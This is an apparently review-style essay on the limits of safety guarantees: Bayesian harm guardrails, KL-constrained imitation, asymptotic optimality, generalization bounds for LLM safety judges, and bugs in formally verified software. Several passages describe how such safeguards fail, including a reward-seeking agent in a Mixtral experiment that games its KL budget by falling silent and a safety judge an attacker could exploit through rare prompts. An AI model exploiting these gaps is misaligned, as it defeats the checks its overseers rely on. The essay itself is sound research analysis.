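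Kosoy measures time by the horizon 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the factor by which the agent discounts each later reward. Total regret grows as the 3/4 power of the horizon, and the number of delegations as the 1/4 power. These rates do not depend on any dimension, but the length of the list, N, matters a great deal. If we set Kosoy's unspecified constant to one, ignore the cost of recoverable errors, and assume two actions and ε = 0.1, the regret bound is nontrivial only for horizons above about 28 million steps when N is 10, and above about 8 × 10^19 steps when N is 1,000. The horizon needed grows slightly faster than the sixth power of N. Kosoy expects that the bound could also take other forms, for example in terms of the number of states and actions.

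A designer therefore has to choose between two risks. A short list gives every world a substantial weight but may leave out the true one. A list of all computable worlds is much less likely to leave it out, but may give it a weight so small that the bound becomes useless.

### Blocking actions that a plausible theory considers harmful

Bayesian weights can also be used to check another agent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed a guardrail of this kind, in which a predictor estimates the probability that an action will cause harm and blocks the action if the estimate is too high. But nobody knows which theory of the world gives the right estimate.

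In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues consider a guardrail that estimates harm using a set of theories, one of which is right. A majority vote among the theories could overrule the right one. If the guardrail instead uses the highest harm estimate from any theory in the set, it can't underestimate the true probability. But it would block everything if the set included every conceivable theory, so it has to exclude implausible ones.

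Bengio and colleagues rank the theories by posterior weight and keep a theory if it has at least a share α of the combined weight of itself and all theories ranked above it. With the four weights from the stairwell example and α = 0.1, the guardrail keeps only the theories with weights 0.6 and 0.3. The theory with weight 0.08 has about 8.2% of the combined 0.98, so it falls short, but α = 0.05 would let it in. They proved that if

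α < δ · w,

then with probability at least 1 − δ the highest estimate among the kept theories is never below the true probability of harm, at any time and for any action. For δ = 0.01, α must be below 0.005 if w is 0.5, and below about 8 × 10^(−33) if w is 2^(−100).

A second theorem covers independent observations from one fixed distribution. In that case, almost all the weight eventually moves to the true theory, and the guardrail can use the single theory with the largest product of weight and estimated harm. The theorem does not give how many observations this takes. It also does not apply to an agent that learns as it acts, because the agent's changing behaviour changes the distribution of the data.

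Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails in a simulated "exploding bandit", in which an agent chooses among 10 arms for up to 25 steps. A hidden string of ten zeros and ones determines the average reward of each arm, so there are 1,024 theories, which the agent initially weights equally. The bandit explodes and ends the episode if any single reward exceeds a limit, so the most rewarding arms are also the most dangerous. The researchers set this limit near the typical average reward of the best arm.

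They ran 10,000 episodes for each guardrail and threshold. When α was close to zero, the guardrail blocked almost every action, and the agent rarely died but earned little. When α was close to one, the guardrail seldom blocked anything, and many episodes ended in an explosion. For values in between, the results were similar to those of a simpler guardrail that averages all theories' harm estimates according to their weights. The cautious guardrail sometimes had more deaths and less reward than the simpler one, and sometimes the opposite. The experiment shows that α controls the trade-off between safety and reward, but not that the cautious guardrail beats averaging.

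The theorem covers only a small part of the tested range of α. Each theory has a weight of 1/1,024, so there is no guarantee unless α is below about 0.001, and a failure probability of 1% requires α below about 0.00001. At larger values of α, the highest estimate exceeded the true probability of harm much more often than the theorem requires, but mostly for the less dangerous actions. When the true probability was 0.5 and α was large, the guardrail usually underestimated it.

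A correct risk estimate at each step also doesn't keep the agent alive for long. If every action carries a 10% risk of an explosion, the chance of at least one within 25 steps is about 93%. Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many deaths when its threshold was 10%.

Bengio and colleagues also point out a problem with how the system learns about harm. Suppose one theory predicts when harm will occur and another predicts when a sensor will report it. While the sensor works, the two make the same predictions, so no amount of data can distinguish them. If the sensor fails, the data will favour the wrong theory. A small enough α probably keeps both theories on the list until the sensor fails. If the correct theory also counts tampering with the sensor as harm, the guardrail has a chance to block the first attempt.

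*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a forum post about this theorem, raises a more basic objection. To know that the true theory has a positive weight, someone would have to check that the system's theories describe the world correctly wherever harm is possible. Anyone who could do that for a system with open-ended tasks would already have solved much of the safety problem. The objection applies to any use in a world that nobody has fully described. It doesn't apply to the exploding bandit, because its designers put the true theory on the list.

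Bengio and colleagues note that if the true theory is missing and the data are independent, the weight moves to the theories whose predictions are closest to the truth. But a theory can predict everyday data almost perfectly and still be wrong about a rare accident, so this result gives no bound on harm. They list as an open problem finding bounds that need only partial theories, which could avoid the need for a single correct model of everything.

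### Staying close to an imitation of a trusted policy

Developers of language models already use a simpler safeguard. They train the model to earn reward but limit its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from a base policy, which is usually a model trained to predict human text. The KL divergence can be thought of as the average amount of evidence, from watching the trained policy act, that the actions came from that policy and not from the base policy. Any policy at a finite KL divergence from the base policy never takes an action that the base policy never takes.

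*RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) showed that this protection can disappear when the base policy only imitates the people the designers trust. Suppose a trusted operator never opens a certain valve, but an imitator trained on the operator's records assigns a probability of one in a thousand to opening it. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero KL divergence from the imitator but infinite KL divergence from the operator.

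Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator with the program-length prior. Suppose an event happens that has never happened before. Cohen and colleagues proved that from then on, there is a policy that earns nearly the highest reward the agent thinks possible, while its KL divergence from the imitator, in bits, stays below

d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v · ξ).

K(U), K(E) and K(v · ξ) are the lengths of the shortest programs that, respectively, compute the reward function, recognize the event, and compute the reward the policy aims at multiplied by the imitator's probability for the history so far. The constant d is small. The bound does not depend on how safely the trusted people behaved or how long the agent keeps acting. This matters because designers impose the limit when they fear that nearly maximal reward would require harmful behaviour.

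The proof uses almost the same device as the proof for the pessimistic agent. Each model of the trusted people has a copy that behaves identently until the new event happens and then pursues reward whatever the consequences. The copy's program is only slightly longer, so its weight is only moderately lower, and earlier data can't favor the original over it. The pessimistic agent avoids new events because it plans for the worst of these copies. In the imitator, the copies give the harmful policy some probability, which a reward-seeking agent can then increase.

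More training data helps very little. As the history grows, fewer simple events remain that have never happened, so K(E) increases. But Cohen and colleagues proved that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than every computable function that goes to infinity. The limit on KL divergence that would keep the agent safe can therefore rise only extremely slowly.

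They looked for the same effect in a real language model, Mixtral-8x7B. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, while the original model played the student and also served as the base policy. An automatic classifier rated how positive the student's replies were, and the agent earned more reward for more positive replies. In each 256-token conversation, the agent's total KL divergence from the base policy was limited to either 10 or 20 nats. Ten nats corresponds to making something about 22,000 times as likely as it was under the base policy.

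The agents learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and receives half the maximum reward, and once both sides were silent, the base model predicted more silence. The agent used most of its budget on the first few empty turns, and staying silent after that used very little. Silence was at least as frequent in longer conversations with the same total budget, even though the budget per token was smaller. When GPT-3.5 compared the transcripts, it rated the base model's teacher above the 10-nat agent in about 85% of cases and above the 20-nat agent in about 89%.

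It seems unlikely that as many as one in 22,000 real teachers would answer a student with repeated silence, so the agents had probably moved further from human behaviour than their budget suggests. The results support the claim that a reward-seeking agent can steer an imitator into simple behaviour for a small one-time penalty. The theorem also requires that the best strategies are generally simple, which the results do not show, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge. Cohen and colleagues did only seven training runs and discarded one because its agent had not learned to earn much reward.

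The proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator. It selects plausible models of the trusted person by the same rule as the harm guardrail and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models gives it. If α is below δ · w, where w is now the prior weight of the correct model of that person, then with probability at least 1 − δ the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person's true probability of taking it. Any policy within a given KL budget of the imitator is then within the same budget of the trusted person, and it cannot take an action that the person would never take.

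When the models disagree, these lowest probabilities add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks for help with the remaining probability. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda proved earlier that the sum of the cubes of the probabilities of asking is finite over all time. This limits the number of questions in T steps to order T^(2/3). Cohen and colleagues could not test the remedy, because nobody knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently. They mention using several trained models in place of the full set, but hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, since the models might all miss the same possibility.

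### Replacing the ideal predictor with a trained one

Any practical version of these agents would use a trained network in place of exact Bayesian weights. Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, studied how much of a guarantee survives this change. Let η be the network's prediction error during training compared with the ideal predictor, in bits and averaged over all possible worlds. Let κ be the largest factor by which the deployed agent visits any situation more often than the training policy did. In a world with prior weight w, the total squared prediction error is at most about

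1.4 · (log₂(1/w) + κ · η / w).

The logarithm accounts for the error made while learning which world is the true one, which even the ideal predictor makes. For w = 2^(−100) it is only 100. The other term divides the training error by w, so with κ = 1 the network's error would have to be below about 8 × 10^(−29) bits to keep this term below 100 too. Suwandi proved that for infinitely many computable worlds there are predictors whose errors reach the order of magnitude of this term, so the penalty for small w is real.

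The full penalty does not always apply. A network can be accurate on average and still fail in one rare world, but only if earlier observations help identify that world. If they give no information about which world the network is in, it would make the same mistakes in common worlds, which would raise its average error, and the factor 1/w disappears. Suwandi also shows how to set a more cautious threshold so that an approximate agent defers to its mentor whenever the ideal agent would. This is not enough to extend the safety result of Golden Handcuffs to the approximate agent, because two agents can defer at the same moments without avoiding the same events.

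LawZero, a nonprofit where Yoshua Bengio is scientific director, has taken a different approach to trained predictors. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, ask how likely training is to produce a dangerous predictor in the first place. They call a predictor dangerous if deploying it behind a guardrail would raise the odds of a specified harmful event by more than a chosen amount, compared with a system that never answers. Their theorem limits the probability of ending up with such a predictor at any point in training to

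C · R.

Suppose all possible predictors are grouped by how well they score on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when the network starts from random settings. C is the most by which training can multiply that share within a group. With made-up values of R = 10^(−12) and C = 10^6, the probability would be at most one in a million. If C were 10^12, the bound would be 1, which every probability satisfies.

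The proof takes only a few lines, and Bengio and colleagues say that it is just algebra once C exists. If there are finitely many groups, some finite C always exists, but it may be too large for the bound to be useful. The argument for a small C is that training never rewards a predictor for what happens after its answers are released, so nothing directly pushes it towards the dangerous ones. They argue that R should be small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, and few possible patterns of error are coordinated in this way. Both arguments are plausible, but neither gives a number for C or R.

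The theorem also measures danger by the ideal Bayesian predictor's beliefs rather than by what would really happen. A predictor can therefore count as safe and still contribute to an accident if the training data contain no sign of the hazard. The theorem does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or agents built on top of the predictor. LawZero's announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), describes the result as a formal case that depends on assumptions, not as an absolute guarantee.

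Bengio and colleagues admit that neither C nor R can be computed directly in practice, but they suggest a way to test the claim that R is small. Researchers could train many predictors from different random starting points and search for dangerous ones among those with similar scores. Finding many would refute the claim, but the test could not prove it.

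## When is a guarantee true but uninformative?

A guarantee helps someone choose between two agents only if an unsafe agent could fail to meet it. Sometimes the bound is so loose that every agent meets it, as when Bengio and colleagues' probability bound reaches 1. In other cases the bound is tight enough, but the theorem establishes a property that unsafe agents also have.

### A property that every policy has

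AIXI is an idealized agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. It gives positive prior weight to every environment that a computer program can simulate and takes the action with the highest expected reward, counting later rewards for less. No computer can run AIXI, but theorists use it as a model of a perfectly general learner. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal. A policy is Pareto optimal in a set of environments if no other policy earns at least as much reward in all of them and more in at least one.

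A guarantee of Pareto optimality can rule out bad policies when the set of environments is small. Suppose a robot must turn left or right in one of two warehouses, both with a stairwell on the left. Turning left is not Pareto optimal, because turning right is better in both. But if the set also includes a warehouse with the stairwell on the right, turning left becomes Pareto optimal, because turning right is worse there.

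Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Suppose policy B did outperform policy A in this way. The two policies must then choose different actions after some first history. Consider an environment that plays out exactly this history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes A's action and 0 forever otherwise. A program can simulate this environment by storing one finite history and one action, so the environment belongs to the class. A gets more reward there than B, which contradicts the assumption that B does at least as well everywhere.

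These constructions, called "buddy environments", are Heaven or Hell problems with Heaven placed wherever A goes. The theorem about AIXI is therefore true, but it is equally true of a policy that drives the robot down the nearest stairs. Using a much smaller class of environments would not make the theorem more informative, since each buddy environment needs only finitely many states.

Hutter also proved that AIXI earns the highest average reward across all environments, weighted by its prior. This property does distinguish better policies from worse ones, but the ranking depends on the prior. For any computable policy, Leike and Hutter construct a "dogmatic" prior that gives most of the weight to a world where the first departure from that policy ends all future reward. With one such prior, AIXI departs from the policy only if it expects less than a tenth of the maximum reward from following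 it. Experience can't correct this belief, because that world behaves normally until the agent departs from the policy. Under another prior, even doing nothing is nearly optimal.

### A property that a trapped agent has

Leike and Hutter reviewed the optimality criteria proposed for such agents and found only one that was not trivial, subjective or impossible to meet. This was weak asymptotic optimality, one of two criteria that Lattimore and Hutter defined in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011). Both criteria use the agent's shortfall at step t, which is how much more value the best policy could still obtain than the agent's own policy, given the agent's history so far.

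- *Strong asymptotic optimality* means that in every computable environment, the shortfall goes to zero with probability 1.
- *Weak asymptotic optimality* means that the average of the shortfalls up to step t goes to zero with probability 1.

Lattimore and Hutter concluded that no agent in their setting could meet the strong criterion. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) later presented a policy that meets it in all computable probabilistic environments, provided the agent looks only a bounded distance ahead.

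The shortfall is measured "after the agent's history so far", so a wrecked robot has a shortfall of zero because no policy could do better from its position. It also has no further regret if the comparison covers only the states it has reached. Leike and Hutter point out that an agent can even achieve weak asymptotic optimality by steering into traps, where the best policy is simple and the rewards may be very low.

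Plaut and colleagues cite two papers from 2021, by He and colleagues and by Liu and Su, that define regret on the agent's own states. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024) contains a small example of the downside this can have. A policy that minimizes its worst-case regret separately in each of two later states has a worst-case regret of 100 over the whole game, while another policy has a worst-case regret of 2.

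Comparing on the agent's own states is harmless if the agent can recover from anything. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines recoverability roughly as still being able to get most of the value by switching to the best policy, even after following the worst one for a while. Plaut and colleagues' measure of catastrophe regret also uses a single sequence of states, so they need the last of their three reductions to compare the agent with a mentor who starts afresh.

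### Why trying everything is dangerous

Asymptotic optimality can also lead an agent into disasters, which is worse than overlooking them. In their paper on the curious cat, Cohen and colleagues assume that the true environment has no Heaven, meaning that no course of action brings the agent's value arbitrarily close to the maximum. They prove that if the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, then any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. An event becomes inaccessible when the agent stops getting recurring, recognizable opportunities to cause it with at least some fixed probability.

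Suppose the robot has gone through a certain door 50 times and found nothing good. In some computable world that matches everything it has seen, the 51st visit brings the maximum reward forever. If the robot never went back, its shortfall in that world would stay large at every later opportunity, so it would not be asymptotically optimal. An asymptotically optimal robot must therefore go back, and the same argument applies to every later visit. Cohen and colleagues call this the "Try Everything" lemma. It covers every course of action that a program can describe, as long as the opportunity keeps coming back.

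If each visit has a 1% chance of destroying the robot, its chance of surviving 1,000 visits is about 0.004%, and this falls toward zero as the visits continue. The robot can survive indefinitely only if the visits stop. Cohen and colleagues would then call it incapacitated, because they argue that an advanced agent in the real world with no means of destroying itself must have lost much of its ability. They compare this to mental hospitals, where staff know that a patient could use even a pen for self-destruction. Calling the agent incapacitated is an interpretation, and they concede that it doesn't fit a chess program, which never had a way to destroy itself. The theorem itself covers any event, including the robot injuring a bystander.

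For weakly asymptotically optimal agents, the slightly weaker conclusion is that either the event happens or opportunities for it stop recurring at a positive rate. Neither result includes a time scale, so the disaster might come only after an astronomically long run. Practical learning programs also have no guarantee across all computable environments. The theorem is therefore an argument against adopting asymptotic optimality as a goal, but is of little use for predicting how soon any existing agent will fail.

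A sensible agent may not be asymptotically optimal. Cohen and colleagues give an example in which one action always gives a reward of 0.5, while another gives 0 until some unknown step, which may never come, and 1 from then on. A Bayesian agent tries the second action early. If it tries again at step 100 and still gets 0, it becomes about 99% sure that the action will never give a reward. Another try is then worth at most about 0.46, so the agent keeps taking the first action. The second action might start giving 1 after the agent has stopped trying it, so the agent is not asymptotically optimal, but most people would call its decision reasonable.

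In a forum post about *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, a co-author recommends leaving exploration to a person or another trusted party. Mentee, the agent Cohen and colleagues propose instead, leaves exploration to a mentor. Its performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and its probability of deferring to the mentor goes to zero. But its reward guarantee, like that of Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, measures performance from wherever the agent has ended up, as Plaut and colleagues note. Mentee's safety depends on the mentor being careful.

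### Bounds above the worst possible error

Generalization bounds concern a property that people do want, namely a low average error on new data. They apply when the new data come from the same distribution as the training data. In a simple version that Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, take as their starting point, with probability at least 1 − δ,

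new error ≤ training error + √((L · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)).

Errors lie between 0 and 1, n is the number of independent training examples, and L is the number of bits needed to write the model down in a code chosen beforehand. When a model needs more bits, training could have selected from more alternatives, so it is more likely that one of them fits the examples by luck.

Classical bounds grow with the number of parameters, so they are useless for large networks. *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (Vashishtha, 2026) puts such bounds above 940% for networks that classify handwritten digits. An error rate cannot exceed 100%, so these bounds are vacuous. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) recounts that Dziugaite and Roy obtained a non-vacuous bound for a small network on the same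 digits in 2017. Their bound applies to a network whose weights are partly random.

Lotfi and colleagues obtained the first non-vacuous bounds for large language models in 2024. They treated each document as one independent example, but a modern model has hundreds of times more parameters than training documents. According to Finzi and colleagues, the bounds therefore required compressing the models so severely that their performance was badly degraded. Later work counts tokens, the word fragments that a language model predicts one at a time, instead of documents.

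The usual measure of error for these models is the loss, which is lower when the model gives the correct next token a higher probability. A loss can be converted into a number of equally likely tokens. If that number is 7, the model is as uncertain on average as someone choosing at random among seven tokens. The table gives this number for two models from *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) and for a typical case that Finzi and colleagues work through.

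| Model | Random guessing | Guaranteed | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 50,000 | 29,000 | 165 |
| Gemma-2B | 257,000 | 12,400 | 86 |
| Typical model in Finzi and colleagues | 50,000 | 45 | 7 |

All three bounds are non-vacuous because they beat random guessing. The bound for GPT-2 Small only barely beats it, and becomes vacuous with 32,000 calibration samples instead of 200,000.

In Finzi and colleagues' typical case, a model is trained on 20 tokens per parameter and stores each parameter in 3 bits. Their guarantee then allows a loss about 1.8 nats above the training loss, which is about 2 nats. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) gives a much shorter description of the trained model. A student model generates its own training text, a teacher model selects which samples the student learns from, and the code records only the selections. This takes about 1 bit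 per parameter at the same ratio of tokens to parameters. Using 1 bit in Finzi and colleagues' formula, and removing the allowance for rounding the parameters, reduces the gap from 1.8 to about 0.7 nats. Qiu and colleagues' bounds are the best so far for this kind of training, and they improve as models grow.

### Low average error and rare disasters

Predicting the next token well is far from behaving safely, but two papers from 2026 bound something closer to what users care about. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied Qwen3.5-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, after training it on tasks whose answers can be checked automatically. They trained a strong teacher, then used it to train a student whose changes to the original model fit into a very short description. In mathematics, programming, general knowledge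 and database queries, the student's guaranteed accuracy exceeds the original model's accuracy by 9% to 51% and is within 6% to 11% of the student's measured accuracy.

*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) bounds the error rates of safety judges, which are models that decide whether another model's answer is safe. The paper adapts five existing judges to new safety data with small add-ons. For one judge with eight billion parameters, the add-on can take as little as 80 bits. On BeaverTails, a set of about 300,000 labelled answers, the adapted judges have a guaranteed error rate of at most 16.9% to 22.6%, depending on the judge. Standard add-ons for the same dataset take 0.8 million to 28 million bits. In the simple formula above, that adds 96 to 570 percentage points to the error bound, compared with about 1 point for 80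 bits.

However, the judges with standard add-ons had error rates 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points lower on test data, so anyone who chose a judge by its guarantee would have picked the less accurate one.

The guarantee also covers only an average over a fixed mix of prompts answered by a fixed model. Lamb and colleagues state that it no longer applies if the model, its settings or the mix of prompts changes. A judge that approves every dangerous answer about one poison, and makes no other mistakes, has an error rate near zero if questions about that poison are rare in the mix, but an attacker would ask only those questions. Zhu and colleagues' bounds also apply only to data like the training data.

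An ordinary test often gives a tighter guarantee of the same kind. If the model is chosen without looking at the test examples, the term with L disappears from the formula. With 10,000 test examples and δ = 0.05, the remaining penalty is about 1.2 percentage points, regardless of the model's size. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways* (2026) describes the best bounds for neural networks as significantly weaker than estimates from held-out data.

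Lamb and colleagues reply that labelled safety data are scarce, and that their method lets developers use all of it for training. Their smallest benchmark has 792 examples. By the simple formula, the margin of error would be about 6 percentage points if half of them were held back for testing, and about 19 if an 80-bit add-on were certified on all of them. Holding back half would still give the tighter guarantee, but it would leave the judge only half the data to learn from.

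Neither method can easily certify that a disaster is very rare. Showing with 95% confidence that a model's error rate is below one in a million takes about three million test examples, even if the model makes no mistakes on any of them.

### What a weak bound can still show

Researchers can defend a weak bound on the grounds that it shows which assumption the guarantee depends on. Kosoy observes that traps make sublinear regret impossible without further assumptions, even for a finite class of environments, and then proves that access to an advisor is sufficient. Designers can learn from these two results what kind of help an agent needs, even though the bound may require an impractically long horizon. Plaut and colleagues' work is valuable for the same reason, although their bound is vacuous for ten dimensions and a million steps.

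This defence depends on the impossibility result, because a positive theorem alone shows only that its assumptions are sufficient. An agent might do just as well without them.

Generalization bounds usually have no such counterpart, so they are weaker evidence about causes. Lamb and colleagues found that ranking the types of add-on by length also ranked them by the strength of their guarantees in 39 of 40 cases, whatever the size of the judge. But their formula includes length, so much of this agreement is built in. Qiu and colleagues provide more persuasive evidence. When they trained a model repeatedly on the same text, their bound was best after about one pass and then got worse, which fits the known tendency of models to begin memorizing repeated data.

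The other defence is that someone may tighten the bound later. This has happened with generalization bounds. Finzi and colleagues showed that the largest part of their gap came from the number of bits per parameter, and a year later Qiu and colleagues greatly reduced that number. But part of this progress came from changing the model. Qiu and colleagues' guarantee covers the student model, and *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* notes that bounds for compressed language models may not hold for the originals.

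Tightening a bound helps only when the guarantee is uninformative because the bound is loose. Pareto optimality in all computable environments has no constant to improve, and an agent that became asymptotically optimal sooner would presumably try dangerous actions sooner too.

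## Where do verified programs still fail?

Formal verification mostly avoids the problem of loose bounds, because a typical theorem about a program contains no numerical bound. It states that the program meets its specification on every input. Engineers have used, tested and attacked verified programs for years, so there is a record of where such programs fail.

### Errors in the code around the proof

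A verified program usually needs unverified code to read its input, send its messages and save its data, and the proof assumes that this code behaves in a certain way. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) checked whether such assumptions hold in practice for three verified distributed systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. In a distributed system, several servers keep copies of the same data and must stay consistent even if some of them crash.

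The researchers read the source code, ran the systems with simulated network and disk faults, and checked whether bugs from one system also occurred in the others. They spent more than eight months on the search and found 16 bugs.

| Place of the bug | IronFleet | Verdi | Chapar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connecting code | 0 | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| Verification tools | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Specification | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
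| Verified protocol logic | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Nine of the eleven bugs in the connecting code could make servers crash or hang. Verdi's connecting code, for example, saves a snapshot of the server's data after every 1,000 events. It erased the old snapshot before the new one was safely on the disk, so a crash between the two steps lost data. This was a failure of the trusted base, because the proof assumed that data was saved correctly.

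One of Chapar's bugs came from a stated assumption that didn't hold. Its algorithms assume a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates through UDP, an internet protocol that can lose or duplicate messages. If an old update arrived twice, the second copy could overwrite newer data. Chapar's developers correctly replied that the theorem's guarantee holds whenever the stated communication properties hold, but UDP doesn't have those properties.

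Compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions, have had similar problems. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs, each with only one correct output. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared their outputs. If one version's output differed from the majority, the compiler that produced it probably had a bug. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM.

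One of the 11 was CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness. Csmith found six bugs in its unverified front end, which prepares the source code for the verified part. One bug, in number conversion, made compiled programs give the wrong answer when comparing −1 with 0 or 1, without a compiler warning. Partly in response, CompCert's main developer extended the verified part to cover such conversions.

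A more recent example is lean-zip, a compression program that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct in Lean, a language for both programs and proofs. One of its main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data under a gigabyte returns the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (Gopinathan, 2026) describes an AI agent's test of the program. Gopinathan first removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent would not know the code was verified. The agent then used fuzzing, running the program on automatically generated inputs 105,823,818 times in about 19 hours.

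One of the two bugs it found was in lean-zip's archive reader, which had no theorems. The reader took the size stated in an archive file without checking it and tried to reserve that much memory. A small file with an enormous stated size could therefore crash the program.

The most disputed case is libcrux, a cryptographic library from the firm Cryspen, which advertised it as formally verified, with "the highest level of assurance". Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026) described a bug from November 2025 and five new ones in libcrux and related Cryspen libraries. By June the list had grown to thirteen, according to Kobeissi's *Verification Theatre* (2026). Kobeissi, who works at Symbolic Software, places nine of them in unverified code.

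| Part | Defect | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Hashing on some ARM processors | Wrong arguments in a substitute for a missing processor instruction | Different keys and signatures from the same seed |
| Versions for different processors | Inconsistent byte order | Decryption failures in the messenger Signal |
| HPKE, a public-key encryption standard | No check for an all-zero shared secret | An attacker can make keys predictable |
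| HPKE | Message counter returns to zero after 2^32 messages | Reuse of a number that must never repeat |
| ECDSA signatures | No rule that picks one of two valid forms | Anyone can turn a signature into a second valid one |
| Ed25519 keys | Extra step before hashing | Keys have 251 random bits instead of 256 |
| AES-GCM decryption | Wrapper mishandles an error that the verified code reports correctly | One malformed message crashes the program |
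| ML-DSA, a signature standard meant to resist quantum computers | A required size check has no effect | Violation of the standard |
| ML-DSA | Faulty decoding of part of the signature | Violation of the standard |

These defects vary in severity. RustSec (2026), a database of security advisories, rates the counter bug as critical, at 9.3 out of 10. The code checked for this problem, but it compared the 32-bit counter with a limit that no 32-bit number can reach. By contrast, Symbolic Software concedes that a key with 251 random bits is still secure against guessing.

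In *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026), which refers to Cryspen as CE Labs, Symbolic Software says that Cryspen closed its proposed fixes, blocked its account and accused it of bad faith, but then adopted the fixes. A Cryspen advisory in the GCVE database (2026) credits Kobeissi with first reporting two of the HPKE problems. Symbolic Software (2026) acknowledges that Cryspen also fixed the two ML-DSA defects on 4 March and credited their discoverer.

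Bhargavan (2026), Cryspen's chief research scientist, responded in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*. He took responsibility for the ARM bug, which was in code that never ran on the machines he used for testing. He said the Ed25519 bug was in an unverified wrapper, promised clearer documentation of what Cryspen verifies, and asked reviewers to work with the firm constructively. Symbolic Software has a commercial interest, since it later released a rival to Cryspen's HPKE library. But Cryspen has acknowledged or fixed at least six of the nine defects, so the reports can't be dismissed as a competitor's complaints.

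### Faults beneath the proof

Even a program with no unverified connecting code depends on the hardware and software that run it. seL4's developers have described this dependence in unusual detail. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which parts of the computer. Its developers proved that its C code behaves exactly as the specification describes and, for some versions, that the compiled machine code matches the C code. Further proofs show that an application cannot change another's data, interfere with its access to resources or learn its secrets without permission.

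The original proof, described in *seL4*, took the compiler for granted, along with the assembly code, the hardware and the code that starts the kernel. The proof about machine code has since removed the compiler from this list for the versions it covers. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* sets out what remains:

- Several hundred lines of hand-written assembly code are correct, including the code that manages caches.
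- About 1,200 lines of start-up code put the kernel into a correct initial state.
- The hardware works as the formal model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it.
- Devices that access memory directly, without going through the processor, are absent or behave properly.
- Secrets can leak only through channels that the hardware model includes.
- The logic is consistent, and the proof checker has checked this proof correctly.

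The proof is also weaker in how it handles memory. The developers had to work out by hand which conditions keep memory behaving normally while the kernel runs. They proved that the kernel meets those conditions, but the proof checker cannot check whether they missed any.

The assumption about leaks is known to be false because the model leaves out timing, which matters for attacks through processor behaviour. The confidentiality theorem is still true, but only for the channels in the model. Other assumptions have failed too, and over the years seL4's developers have found small defects in every class of unverified kernel code, including start-up code and code that relied on assumptions about the compiler or the hardware.

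The other bug in the lean-zip experiment was of this kind and was more serious than the crash in the archive reader. It was in the Lean runtime, the C++ code that compiled Lean programs rely on. To reserve memory for an array, the runtime added the size of a short header to the requested size. If the request was close to the largest number the computer can represent, the sum wrapped around to a very small number. The program could then write far more data than the reserved memory could hold. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time, so even a program with a complete and correct proof could have it. A release on 14 April fixed the bug and also makes any future overflow of this type crash the program (Lean, 2026).

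A model can also leave out a limit that the real machine has. In Verdi, one function generated from verified code calls itself once for every log entry that another server has missed. If that server had fallen behind by more than 500,000 requests, the calls used up the memory available for them and the program crashed. Fonseca and colleagues count this bug among those in the connecting code, but the function met its specification, and the proof didn't cover how much memory it would use.

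CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor had a similar gap. One instruction has room for a 16-bit number, but the model set no limit, so CompCert sometimes produced that instruction with a number too large to fit. The assembler, the unverified program that handles CompCert's output, rejected these instructions, so no wrong program resulted.

### Wrong specifications and unchecked proofs

IronFleet's servers recognize a request they have already carried out and do not repeat it, which matters if the request is, for example, a bank transfer. But the specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues switched the feature off by changing seven lines of code, and the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and did not consider it a bug, but they added a comment to the code to make it clear. Chapar's specification error was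 a check in an example application that could never fail because it tested something already known to be true.

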